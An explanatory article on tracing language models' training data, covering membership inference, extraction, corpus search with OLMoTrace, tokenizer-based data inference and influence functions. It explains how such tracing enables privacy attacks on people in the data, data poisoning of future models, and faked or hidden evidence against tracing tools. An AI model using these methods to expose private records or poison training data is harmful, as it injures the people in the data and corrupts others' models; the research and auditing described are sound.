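# Tracing a Model's Training Data and Exploiting What Is Found

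## What it means to trace a model's training data

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and it writes answers, summaries or code by picking one piece after another. It learns those probabilities from a very large collection of documents, called the training corpus, and the finished model retains information from those documents. Tracing means working back from the model to the documents. Developers do it to find faults, and writers do it to find out whether somebody took their work. People can also use the same methods to read text they were never meant to see.

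In an invented example, a clinic sends a patient a letter that gives her name and diagnosis and describes a bad reaction to a drug. A mistake in the clinic's website makes the letter public for a few months. During that time, a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, copies it.

### From web page to chatbot

Most developers don't publish their training corpus. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the one it used for its Olmo 3 models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give figures for each step of building it. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Using simple rules, they removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. They then added academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics and Wikipedia,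 and drew the final training mix from the whole pool. Web pages make up 76% of that mix, PDFs 14% and code 7%. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same procedure for a newer model with a corpus more than three times the size.

The filters would quite possibly have caught the letter if it was a PDF. The Olmo team had one model check the first page of each PDF for sensitive personal details and another identify the type of document. The team then removed types not intended for the public, about 5% of the PDFs remaining at that stage. But if the clinic's site showed the letter as an ordinary web page, only the web rules would have applied, and the ones that Ettinger and colleagues describe check for spam, odd lengths, repetition and the wrong language, but not for diagnoses.

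Even if a letter passed every filter, the model may have trained on it several times, once or never. The team left out much of the web pool and repeated documents it rated highly. The pool held 9.67 billion documents, and the final mix held 3.15 billion.

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts all this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The Olmo 3 mix comes to 5.93 trillion tokens, but the count depends on the tokenizer. *SwaFlow* (2026) uses a different one and counts 6.35 trillion in the same mix, though a small part of the gap is repeated text that the Olmo team removed and the SwaFlow team kept.

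Pretraining is the first and by far the largest training run. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until the model predicts the corpus well. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as worked mathematics problems or example conversations. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the data for the last stages of Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining mix. A letter can also enter here, for instance if a clinic fine-tunes a model on its correspondence.

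*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes a deployed model from the system around it, which includes the chat window and any filters on inputs and outputs. A filter may keep the letter off the screen even though the weights still contain it.

### Loss and memorization

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text *x* of *L* tokens it is the average negative log-probability per token:

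$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token of the letter gets a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If every token gets 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Pretraining lowers the loss over the whole corpus, so texts in the corpus tend to have a lower loss than similar texts outside it. Much of the work on tracing is based on that difference.

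A low loss can also mean that a text is easy to guess. Any decent model will continue "once upon a" with "time", and most of a clinic's polite closing sentence is nearly as predictable. Memorization is the narrower case in which a model's weights encode a specific training text, so that the text can be reproduced. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) look for it by checking whether a model gives a text a higher probability than it gives comparable texts that it never trained on.

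Not all learning is memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the difference with two generated images. When researchers prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a grainy near-copy of a photograph from its training data. Another generator, DALL·E 3, drew a recognizable Darth Vader after a bicycle accident in Telford, although no such picture existed to copy.

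### Three questions about one letter

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. If a stranger asks a chatbot about the drug and the answer mentions the patient's rare reaction, the letter may have contributed a little, alongside a package leaflet and a dozen forum posts. Some methods search the corpus for similar text. Others, such as influence functions, estimate how the model would change if one example were given more or less weight in training. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) also use "attribution" for whole datasets, as when a developer credits a skill to a particular collection. They point out that many outputs, such as "grass is green", need no source.

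Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular record, such as a letter, was in a model's training data. An investigator can attempt it without first seeing a suspicious answer from the model. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. This distinction is less clear when slightly different copies of a record exist. If the corpus contains only a version of the letter with one typing error corrected, the original is a non-member by a strict test. Cooper and colleagues therefore count near-copies as members, since the model has trained on the content either way.

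Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. A convincing extraction also establishes membership if the text is too unusual for the model to have generated without training on it. A failed extraction doesn't rule out membership, because models don't memorize everything they train on, and there may be no known prompt that brings out what they did memorize. Membership doesn't establish attribution either, since the letter could be in the corpus and have no measurable effect on the answer about the drug.

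Models can also invade privacy without using the letter, by guessing someone's age, job or location from indirect clues in what they write. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) treats this as a separate problem.

People have different reasons for tracing training data. A developer whose model keeps giving a wrong dose wants attribution, which means finding the pages responsible, so that they can be removed. Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, list bias and noisy data among the faults that tracing can locate. Rights holders first want to establish membership, which means whether their work was in the training data. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it backed its claim with long passages of its own articles in GPT-4's output, which OpenAI called misuse of the product. What a rights holder needs next depends on the remedy. Wührl and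 colleagues note that a blanket license fee may not require fine-grained attribution, whereas a writer who wants public credit does need it. Auditors want to check what a developer claims about its data. The patient wants to know whether her letter is in the training data and who can read it.

Competitors also want to know what a model was trained on, since the choice of data is part of what makes one model better than another. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) links companies' growing secrecy about data to this competition. Attackers may want any of the three answers.

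### What each level of access permits

How much of a model's training data someone can trace depends on what they can see. Black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs, and in practice there are two levels of it.

The lower grade of access is text alone, which is what ordinary chatbot users get. It is enough to try extraction and to run some membership tests. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a membership test that uses only a model's text outputs.

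The higher grade of access adds the probability of each token, so anyone with a copy of the letter can compute its loss directly. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, call this gray-box access and describe a way to do without it. They repeatedly ask the model for the next word and estimate each word's probability from how often that word, or one close in meaning, comes back. On open models they took 100 samples per word, so a 32-word passage needs 3,200 queries for a rough estimate of the loss. On commercial models they cut the samples to 10 to save money.

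According to user posts, not company statements, some of the newest commercial models no longer return these probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that they are unavailable for "reasoning models". *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, reports that these models don't return them either, although their predecessor did.

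White-box access also includes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen can compute the loss of any text without filters or paying per query. They can also inspect the model's internal computations. *AttenMIA* (2026) scores membership from attention, the internal signals by which a model weighs earlier tokens against one another, without access to the training corpus. Most influence estimates also require the weights.

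Anyone with access to the corpus can check membership by searching it. The patient could search the Olmo 3 data for her letter. Attribution would still be hard, because finding the letter doesn't show that it shaped any particular answer.

Few outsiders get that much access. Auditors keep asking for more, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, explain why companies resist. Deeper access could expose trade secrets and private information, and even ordinary query access has let people extract training data and train copies of a model on its outputs. In their experiments on fairness, manipulated audits and lie detection, more data or computing power could sometimes make up for less access. The 3,200 queries similarly substitute for deeper access.

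Current proposals would give auditors more access to models than to data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists output probabilities, privacy-preserving access to weights, and summaries of training data. The highest level of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes a model's internal signals and a detailed breakdown of its datasets. Neither a summary nor a breakdown would help the patient much, because she would learn little more than that the corpus contains web pages.

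### Counting the mistakes

Unless someone can search the corpus, a membership test is a statistical guess. It can miss texts that were in the training data (members) or flag texts that were not (non-members). The true positive rate is the share of members the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Most tests give each text a score and flag those above a threshold, so a stricter threshold lowers both rates. AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

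Cooper and colleagues ran a simple test on an earlier Olmo model, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and flagged the passage if the model continued it word for word. The AUC column here is calculated from the share of passages flagged in each group, with ties counting as half.

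| Length of continuation | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 0.53 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.50 |

Flags from the 50-token test deserve far more trust than flags from the short test. The 50-token test flags members at about 18 times the rate of non-members, against 4 times for the short test. Both tests look useless by AUC, and the 50-token test looks slightly worse. The 0.04% false positive rate is, if anything, too high, since it rests on a single flagged passage that turned out not to be a genuine non-member.

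If someone ran the 10-token test, with its false positive rate of 1.84%, on a million letters of which a thousand were in the corpus, it would flag about 75 of those thousand and more than 18,000 letters that the developer never used. Researchers therefore often report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. Niu and colleagues use 5% alongside AUC, but that is still a lot of wrongly flagged letters if the purpose is to accuse somebody.

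### From tracing to attack

In an attack built on tracing, the attacker first learns something about the data. This might be that the letter is in it, what the letter says, which websites the developer draws on, or how a tracing tool assigns its scores. The attacker then uses that knowledge against someone or something.

The target may be a person in the data. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on letters to its cancer patients, extracting a letter exposes the patient directly, but just showing that a letter was in the training data reveals a diagnosis. For a model trained on text from the open web, the same finding shows only that the letter was once online.

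The target may instead be the developer's next model. Developers go back to the same kinds of sources, so someone who knows which ones can try data poisoning, adding or altering training data to change how a model behaves. The target may also be the tracing system. Someone who knows how a test assigns its scores could fake evidence that a developer used their work, and a developer could use the same knowledge to hide that it used someone's work.

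Tracing and exploitation can fail independently. A membership test may be too weak to reveal anything, and text extracted from a model may already be easy to find online. Someone who knows that a site feeds a corpus may still be unable to edit the site. Tracing is also hard to police, because a patient's lawyer and a blackmailer could send the model exactly the same queries.

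## Finding sources by text search and by clues in the model

If a developer publishes its training corpus, anyone can search it for a sentence from the model's answer. Most developers don't, so investigators have to work from whatever is released with the model, such as its list of tokens. Both approaches take far less computation than estimating influence, but both make it easy to conclude too much from the results.

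### Searching an open corpus

OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI offers with its Olmo chatbots, highlights the parts of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and lists the documents containing them (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). For the model Olmo 2 32B, it searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) that the model trained on, including the fine-tuning data.

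Scanning that much text for every query would take too long, so the tool uses an index that its developers build in advance with a search engine called infini-gram. Infini-gram treats the corpus as one long line of tokens. A suffix is everything from one position to the end, so there are as many suffixes as tokens. Infini-gram sorts the suffixes as a dictionary sorts words and stores their starting positions in that order, in a list called a suffix array. All occurrences of "a bad reaction to the drug" are next to each other in the list because their suffixes begin with the same words. To find them, the program checks the middle of the list, determines which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the process on that half. About 40 steps are enough for a trillion entries. According to *Infini-gram* (2024), the text and index together take seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for the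 Olmo 2 data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) instead uses a compressed index over raw text, with the aim of searching petabyte-sized corpora.

OLMoTrace then goes through five steps.

1. It finds the longest matching spans. For each position in the answer, the program searches for the entire rest of the answer. The corpus almost never contains that, but the search still ends at the place in the sorted list where the text would have stood. The corpus passage that agrees with the answer for longest must be one of the two neighbors at that place, so one search gives the length of the match. The program drops any span that lies inside a longer one, runs past the end of a sentence or cuts a word in half.
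2. It keeps the rare spans. The program multiplies together the corpus frequencies of all the tokens in a span and keeps the spans with the smallest products, which are the long ones and those with unusual words. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span. If more than ten contain it, the program picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and also snippets that come from the same document.
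5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search.

For a query *q* and a document *d*, the usual form of BM25 is:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

Here *f(t,d)* is how often the word *t* occurs in the document, |*d*| is the document's length, avg is the average length, and *k* and *b* are constants. The factor idf(*t*) is large for words that few documents contain. A document therefore scores higher for each query word it contains, especially rare ones. The tenth repetition of a word adds little, and a longer document with the same word counts scores lower. OLMoTrace uses the user's question and the model's answer together as the query. BM25 doesn't account for meaning or use the model, but it has proved hard to beat, even with gradient-based attribution methods that need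 far more compute.

The tool is fast enough to use in a chat window. Each token of an answer needs about 960 disk reads, and the disks can do 80,000 reads a second, so a 458-token answer should take about 5.5 seconds. Over 98 real conversations where answers averaged that length, Liu and colleagues measured 4.46 seconds.

The relevance of the results is less impressive. Liu and colleagues had a human expert rate how well the documents fit the topic of the conversation, from 0 to 3, and counted a 2 or a 3 as relevant. In an early version, 63.0% of the top documents and 46.2% of the top five were relevant. GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with the expert's (a correlation of 0.73), so the team used them to tune the tool. Ranking spans by rarity instead of length helped most with the top document. By GPT-4o's ratings alone, the final version reached 63.3% for the top document and 55.1% for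 the top five, so the top document was still off topic in more than a third of conversations. The ratings also measure only topic, so a document could get a 3 even if the model had learned nothing from it.

An open index puts the privacy of people in the corpus at risk. Liu and colleagues warn that the tool makes personal information in the training data easier to find. If the clinic's letter were in the Olmo 2 data and a chatbot answer repeated one of its odder phrases, any user could click through to 500 tokens of the letter, which would probably be most of it.

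### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues say plainly that users shouldn't treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

Some phrases match by chance, because people and models reuse a great deal of language. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, with ordinary prompts, 7% to 15% of the text that models wrote consisted of strings of at least 50 characters (only eight or nine words) that also appear on the Internet. *InfiniSearch* (2026) gives an example in which someone asked an Olmo model about vicarious trauma, the distress that people can suffer from working with trauma victims. OLMoTrace found the answer's list of symptoms word for word, but in documents about quite different causes.

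Matches may also fall in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of moral judgments, ran OLMoTrace on structured answers from Olmo 2 32B. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The tool therefore provides little information about the decisions, but the figures don't prove that decisions depend less on the training data, because the decision is presumably also the shortest part of an answer.

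Text search can also fail in the opposite way, because knowledge can pass from a document to an answer without any shared wording. If the letter records that the patient "came out in hives an hour after the first tablet" and a chatbot's answer is that "some people develop a rash soon after starting treatment", no long span matches, even if the letter was the model's only source. The same problem occurs in computer code, where a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method, on a scale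 where 100 means that the true source always comes first.

Newer search tools therefore accept near matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches a corpus of more than a trillion tokens for phrases similar but not identical to a query, although the queries in its main tests had ten tokens or fewer. InfiniSearch also doesn't require exact matches, but it was tested on a full-sized corpus only in a case study, because no benchmark existed for search at that scale. Searching for near matches finds sources that exact search misses, but it also finds more documents that resemble the answer only by chance.

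### A test with invented facts

Source-finding tools are hard to score on real data because nobody knows the true sources. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem by having three language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places, events and technical concepts that don't exist. They removed near-duplicates and anything that seemed to match a real subject, which left 3,537 articles they call FakeWiki. They then continued the pretraining of nine small open-weight models (about 1 to 8 billion weights) on this text, and asked each model five short questions per article. A model that correctly answers a question about an invented bridge probably learned the answer from FakeWiki.

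The collection also includes rewritten versions of each article, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which don't. An anti-document keeps the topic, the name and much of the wording of an article but deletes or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. If the question is when the bridge opened, the anti-document describes the same bridge but omits the date or changes it. A method based only on resemblance will rank anti-documents highly.

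Li and colleagues asked the questions plainly and in four disguised forms. A method's score is the share of answers for which its top ten documents include a correct source, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Content words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
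| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

The existing methods are eleven variants of text search, and the table uses whichever did best for each model and form of question, which favors them. Most compare texts by meaning. The two that compare wording, both based on a technique called MinHash, found the source at most 0.1% of the time on the two models with the most detailed results, partly because a one-line answer shares little text with a whole article. BM25 was not among the eleven, so the results don't show how OLMoTrace's ranking would have done. The choice of existing methods matters somewhat. Li and colleagues compare only seven in another version of the abstract, where the best scores 35.0%.

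ScoringModel, the winner, is a small neural network that learns to match answers to their sources. Li and colleagues trained it on answers with known sources from 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. An auditor of a real corpus would rarely have such training data, and the network also requires white-box access because it uses the language model's internal signals. SteerFuse needs no training. It combines a text search with a measure of whether reading a document pushes the model's internal state toward the answer, but the text search accounted for about 96% of the gain from combining the two.

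All these scores would probably drop on a real corpus. In FakeWiki, a method has to pick from a few thousand articles and their variants, while the Olmo 2 data contains 3.2 billion documents, many of which repeat the same facts.

### What a tokenizer reveals about a secret corpus

Even when the corpus is secret, the tokenizer is often public, because customers pay per token and want to count tokens in advance. Developers build tokenizers from text too, usually with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, finds the pair that occurs together most often in the text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until it has as many tokens as the developer wants. Once "th" is a token, for example, "th" and "e" may merge into "the". The tokenizer includes an ordered list of merges, and the order reflects how common each pair was. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge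 joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is rare in prose but very common in code.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this into a way of calculating the mix of languages and sources. The investigator collects sample text for each category, such as English, French and code, and replays the merges on the samples. If category *i* makes up a share α*ᵢ* of the tokenizer's data, the pair *m* that the algorithm chose at step *t* must have been at least as common as any other pair *p*:

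$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m}^{(t)} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)}$$

Here *c* is how often a pair occurs in the sample for category *i* at that step.

In an invented example, the data contains only English and code, and the samples of each are the same size. A semicolon followed by a line break occurs 90 times in the code sample and 2 times in the English one, while "t" followed by "h" occurs 10 times in code and 50 times in English. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, code must make up at least 37.5% of the data, because with a smaller share "th" would have been more frequent. At another step, the tokenizer merges a pair with counts of 5 in code and 30 in English before one with counts of 40 and 1, so code must make up at most 45.3%. Thousands of merges give thousands of such limits. Some conflict because the samples never match the real data exactly, so the method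 looks for the shares that violate the limits least.

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. Their squared errors convert to a typical error of about 0.015 percentage points for ten languages and 1.3 points for five kinds of mostly English text, such as books and Wikipedia, which share most of their vocabulary. The error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points when they used Wikipedia samples to analyze tokenizers trained on web pages. This last figure is a better guide to commercial tokenizers, because the investigator never has the data they were trained on.

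With this method, Hayase and colleagues estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on 99% English text, GPT-3.5's on 63% code, the early Claude tokenizer on 57.5% code, and GPT-4o's on 39% text in languages other than English. Much of this fits what the companies had said. But for Meta's first Llama model, they estimated that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's training data, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix from the model. If so, the estimate may be right for the tokenizer's data but not for the model's.

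### From proportions to particular sources

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) later tested whether one particular website was in a tokenizer's data. They trained tokenizers on half of a set of 4,133 websites and tried to tell which half. For each site, they compared the target tokenizer with reference tokenizers they had trained with and without that site, and looked for tokens that tend to appear only when the site is included. The AUC was 0.693 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.771 with 200,000, the size that OpenAI uses, so larger vocabularies reveal more. Merge order, which works well for estimating proportions, was no better than guessing for this task.

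Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why. A string becomes a token only if it is common enough in the data. Strings that are common everywhere become tokens whether or not any one site is included, so they are not evidence that the site was used. A string that is frequent on one site but rare elsewhere may have become a token only because that site was in the data. Scoring sites by these rare tokens raised the AUC to 0.875, using 20 reference tokenizers instead of Tong and colleagues' 96. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 36.8% of member sites. Both teams attacked tokenizers that they had trained themselves, on websites from the same collection as their reference data. Attacking a commercial tokenizer from outside would be harder.

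*Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out that a model can run without its merge list, so developers could keep the list private. That would hinder estimates of proportions but do little against the website tests, which use the vocabulary.

None of this helps the patient, because one letter can't make a string common enough to become a token. Names that do become tokens appear on a great many pages. One example is "davidjl", a Reddit user's name that is a token in OpenAI's tokenizers.

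Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the Chinese tokens of more than two characters in the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. They classed 46.6% of them as polluted, mostly phrases from gambling and adult websites, compared with 1.0% for Qwen's vocabulary and zero for GPT-4's. Tokens that come earlier in the vocabulary are more common, so the team could also estimate from a token's position how often its text occurred. They estimated that pages related to one adult performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They checked the approach on open datasets, but only OpenAI could check the 0.5% estimate.

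A phrase in the vocabulary was common in the tokenizer's data, but the model may not have trained on it much. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes how this mismatch produces "glitch tokens", which a model has rarely or never seen and may answer with nonsense. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could explain 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal ones, and often couldn't repeat the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older tokenizer splits the same phrases into smaller pieces, repeated every one.

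### The tokens of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The model card, *gpt oss*, describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The card also states that the tokenizer extends the one from GPT-4o, and GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary. Anyone could therefore inspect the open weights for signs of how training had affected tokens that OpenAI's closed models also use.

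An independent researcher did so in September 2025, starting with the embeddings. A token's embedding is the row of numbers that the model looks up whenever the token appears, and training adjusts these numbers. The size of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. About 936 tokens had embeddings with a size near 2, including reserved control tokens and stray bytes. The researcher took these to be tokens that never occurred in training, and suggested that weight decay had shrunk their embeddings. Weight decay is a common training technique that pulls weights slightly toward zero at every step, so a row that no text updates should shrink.

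The largest English embeddings, around 212 to 247, belonged to words such as "accordingly" and "code", which are common or typical of step-by-step reasoning. The largest in other scripts, around 195 to 214, included words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. These high values are odd, because weight decay should have shrunk these embeddings too if the words and phrases had hardly appeared in training.

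The researcher then tested five models from the GPT-5 and gpt-oss families on the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings, asking each model four times to translate each token and name its language. Of the 49 tokens in the published table, GPT-5 got 18 right all four times, while all five models got 11 wrong every time. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly.

A correct answer is good evidence that the token appeared in the training data. The model receives a token as a single number, without the characters inside it, so it can give the token's meaning only if it was trained on that token. The question therefore works as a membership test for a short phrase, and once somebody has found tokens worth trying, it requires only the model's text output. A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because the phrase may have appeared a few times in training without the model learning it.

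To find out where the phrases came from, the researcher searched GitHub, a code-sharing site. Phrases with more hits there tended to get more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.448. Some hits were spam, and others were blocklists of phrases for content filters to remove. The researcher acknowledged that this doesn't prove GitHub was the source. A phrase with many hits on GitHub may just be common across the web.

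Readers raised several objections. One was that developers often exempt embeddings from weight decay. In that case the 936 small embeddings may have stayed near their random starting values, and the argument about fading fails, although the tokens could still be absent from the training data. Another was that too many factors influence the size of an embedding to draw conclusions from it without further experiments. A third was that many of the researcher's translations from Chinese were wrong, which would also affect the scoring of the answers. The first two objections do not undermine the test of the models' knowledge, since it uses embedding size only to choose which tokens to try.

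The evidence shows that GPT-5 trained on phrases that adult websites use, but it doesn't show that the phrases came from those websites. This is the most important objection to the claim that they did. The phrases could have come from a blocklist, spam on a hacked page, or advertisements that pirates insert into film subtitles. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese news site's page in mC4, a public web corpus. Its content is mostly normal, but one gambling phrase appears 67 times, at the top and bottom of the page.

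## Estimating which training examples caused an output

Text search finds documents that resemble an answer, but it doesn't show whether they contributed to it. To learn whether a document did, an investigator would have to remove it from the corpus, retrain the model and see how the answer changed. Doing this for each of billions of documents would be too expensive, so researchers estimate the result with a formula called an influence function. They can only approximate the formula on a large model, and in tests from late 2026 the approximations often missed the documents the model had learned a fact from.

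### The effect of removing one example

Suppose that a chatbot's answer about the drug mentions hives. The query is the text under investigation, in this case the question and the answer together. The leave-one-out effect of the clinic's letter is the change in the query's loss when somebody removes the letter and retrains the model:

$$\text{effect}(z,q)=\text{loss}(q;\theta_{-z})-\text{loss}(q;\theta)$$

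Here *z* is the training example, *q* is the query, *θ* is the model's weights, and *θ₋z* is the weights after retraining without *z*. A positive effect means the model predicts the answer less well without the letter, so the letter supported the answer, while a negative effect means the letter made the answer less likely. Some papers use the opposite sign, but all scores below follow this convention.

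Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out problems with the definition. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs on the same corpus can differ by more than the effect of one letter. The definition also misses the combined effect of examples. If the corpus contains ten copies of the letter, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each copy gets an effect near zero even if the ten together taught the model everything it knows about the reaction.

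### Deriving the influence function

The trick is to turn the example's weight in training down slightly and calculate how the model would respond. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over *n* examples. Give example *z* a small extra weight *ε*:

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(z_i;\theta)+\varepsilon\,\text{loss}(z;\theta)$$

Setting *ε* = 0 gives the original model, and *ε* = −1/*n* removes the example. The derivation also uses the gradient, written ∇, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases.

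1. At the lowest point of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. This has to stay true when *ε* changes, so the weights must move to restore the balance.
2. Differentiating that condition gives the speed at which they move, $d\theta/d\varepsilon=-H^{-1}\nabla\text{loss}(z)$. *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
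3. Multiplying by the query's gradient turns the movement of the weights into a change in the query's loss, and multiplying by −1/*n* turns the small change into a full removal.

The result is the influence function:

$$\text{effect}(z,q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\text{loss}(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\text{loss}(z)$$

The last factor, the training gradient, describes how the letter pulls on the weights, and the inverse Hessian describes how far they move in response. Removing one letter hardly moves the weights where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the corpus holds them in place, but it moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The query gradient picks out the movements that affect this answer. A letter therefore scores high if it pulls on the same weights as the answer, in the same direction, and little else in the corpus constrains those weights. The factor 1/*n*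 is the same for every example, so researchers drop it when they only want a ranking.

### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose a training corpus consists of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a model has a single weight *θ*, which is its guess for the next number. The loss on a number *x* is (*θ* − *x*)²/2, so the best guess is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. Removing the 10 means setting *ε* to −1/4, so the formula gives an estimated shift of −6/4 = −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 2.

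The formula underestimates the change because it uses the Hessian from before the 10 was removed. Each of the four numbers supplies a quarter of the curvature, so removing the 10 leaves three-quarters of it, and the guess moves by 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2. With a million numbers, the same error would be one part in a million, but it isn't negligible for every example in a large corpus. If the letter is the only text about the reaction, it supplies much of the curvature in the directions it pushes the parameters, and the formula may badly underestimate its effect.

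The last step of the derivation adds another error because it treats the query's loss as a straight line. If the query is the number 3, the original model's loss on it is 0.5. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change this loss by −1.5, to −1, but a squared error can't be negative. The guess actually moves from 4 to 2, which is just as far from 3, so the loss doesn't change.

Language models also don't meet the formula's assumptions. The formula requires weights at the exact minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, but developers usually stop training earlier, and a neural network's loss surface has flat and downward-curving directions in which the inverse Hessian doesn't exist or makes no sense. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the curvature. According to work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, with such fixes the formula no longer estimates quite the same thing as retraining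 without the example.

### Shortcuts for large models

The smaller of the two model designs in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments has about 125 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Its Hessian would still have nearly 16 quadrillion entries and fill about 62 petabytes, and inverting it would be even harder than storing it. Storing a full gradient for every training document is also impractical, so most methods compress each gradient with a random projection, which mixes millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. The methods differ mainly in how they handle the Hessian.

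Gradient similarity gives a document a high score if its gradient points in the same direction as the query's. It does not account for how strongly the rest of the corpus constrains the weights.

TRAK estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients of the training documents, so it inverts a matrix with thousands of rows rather than millions. It replaces the loss with the log-odds of the correct token, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which simplifies the math, and then multiplies by a correction factor to convert back to the ordinary loss.

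TrackStar also estimates curvature from compressed gradients. It adds information from the queries' gradients to this estimate to give less weight to directions that many queries share. It also scales every gradient to the same length so that a few documents with huge gradients can't fill the top of each ranking.

In theory, K-FAC comes closest to the real curvature. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's block of the Hessian with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two matrices have about 10 million in total. EK-FAC corrects the approximation with one more pass over the data, but this changed the rankings very little in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests.

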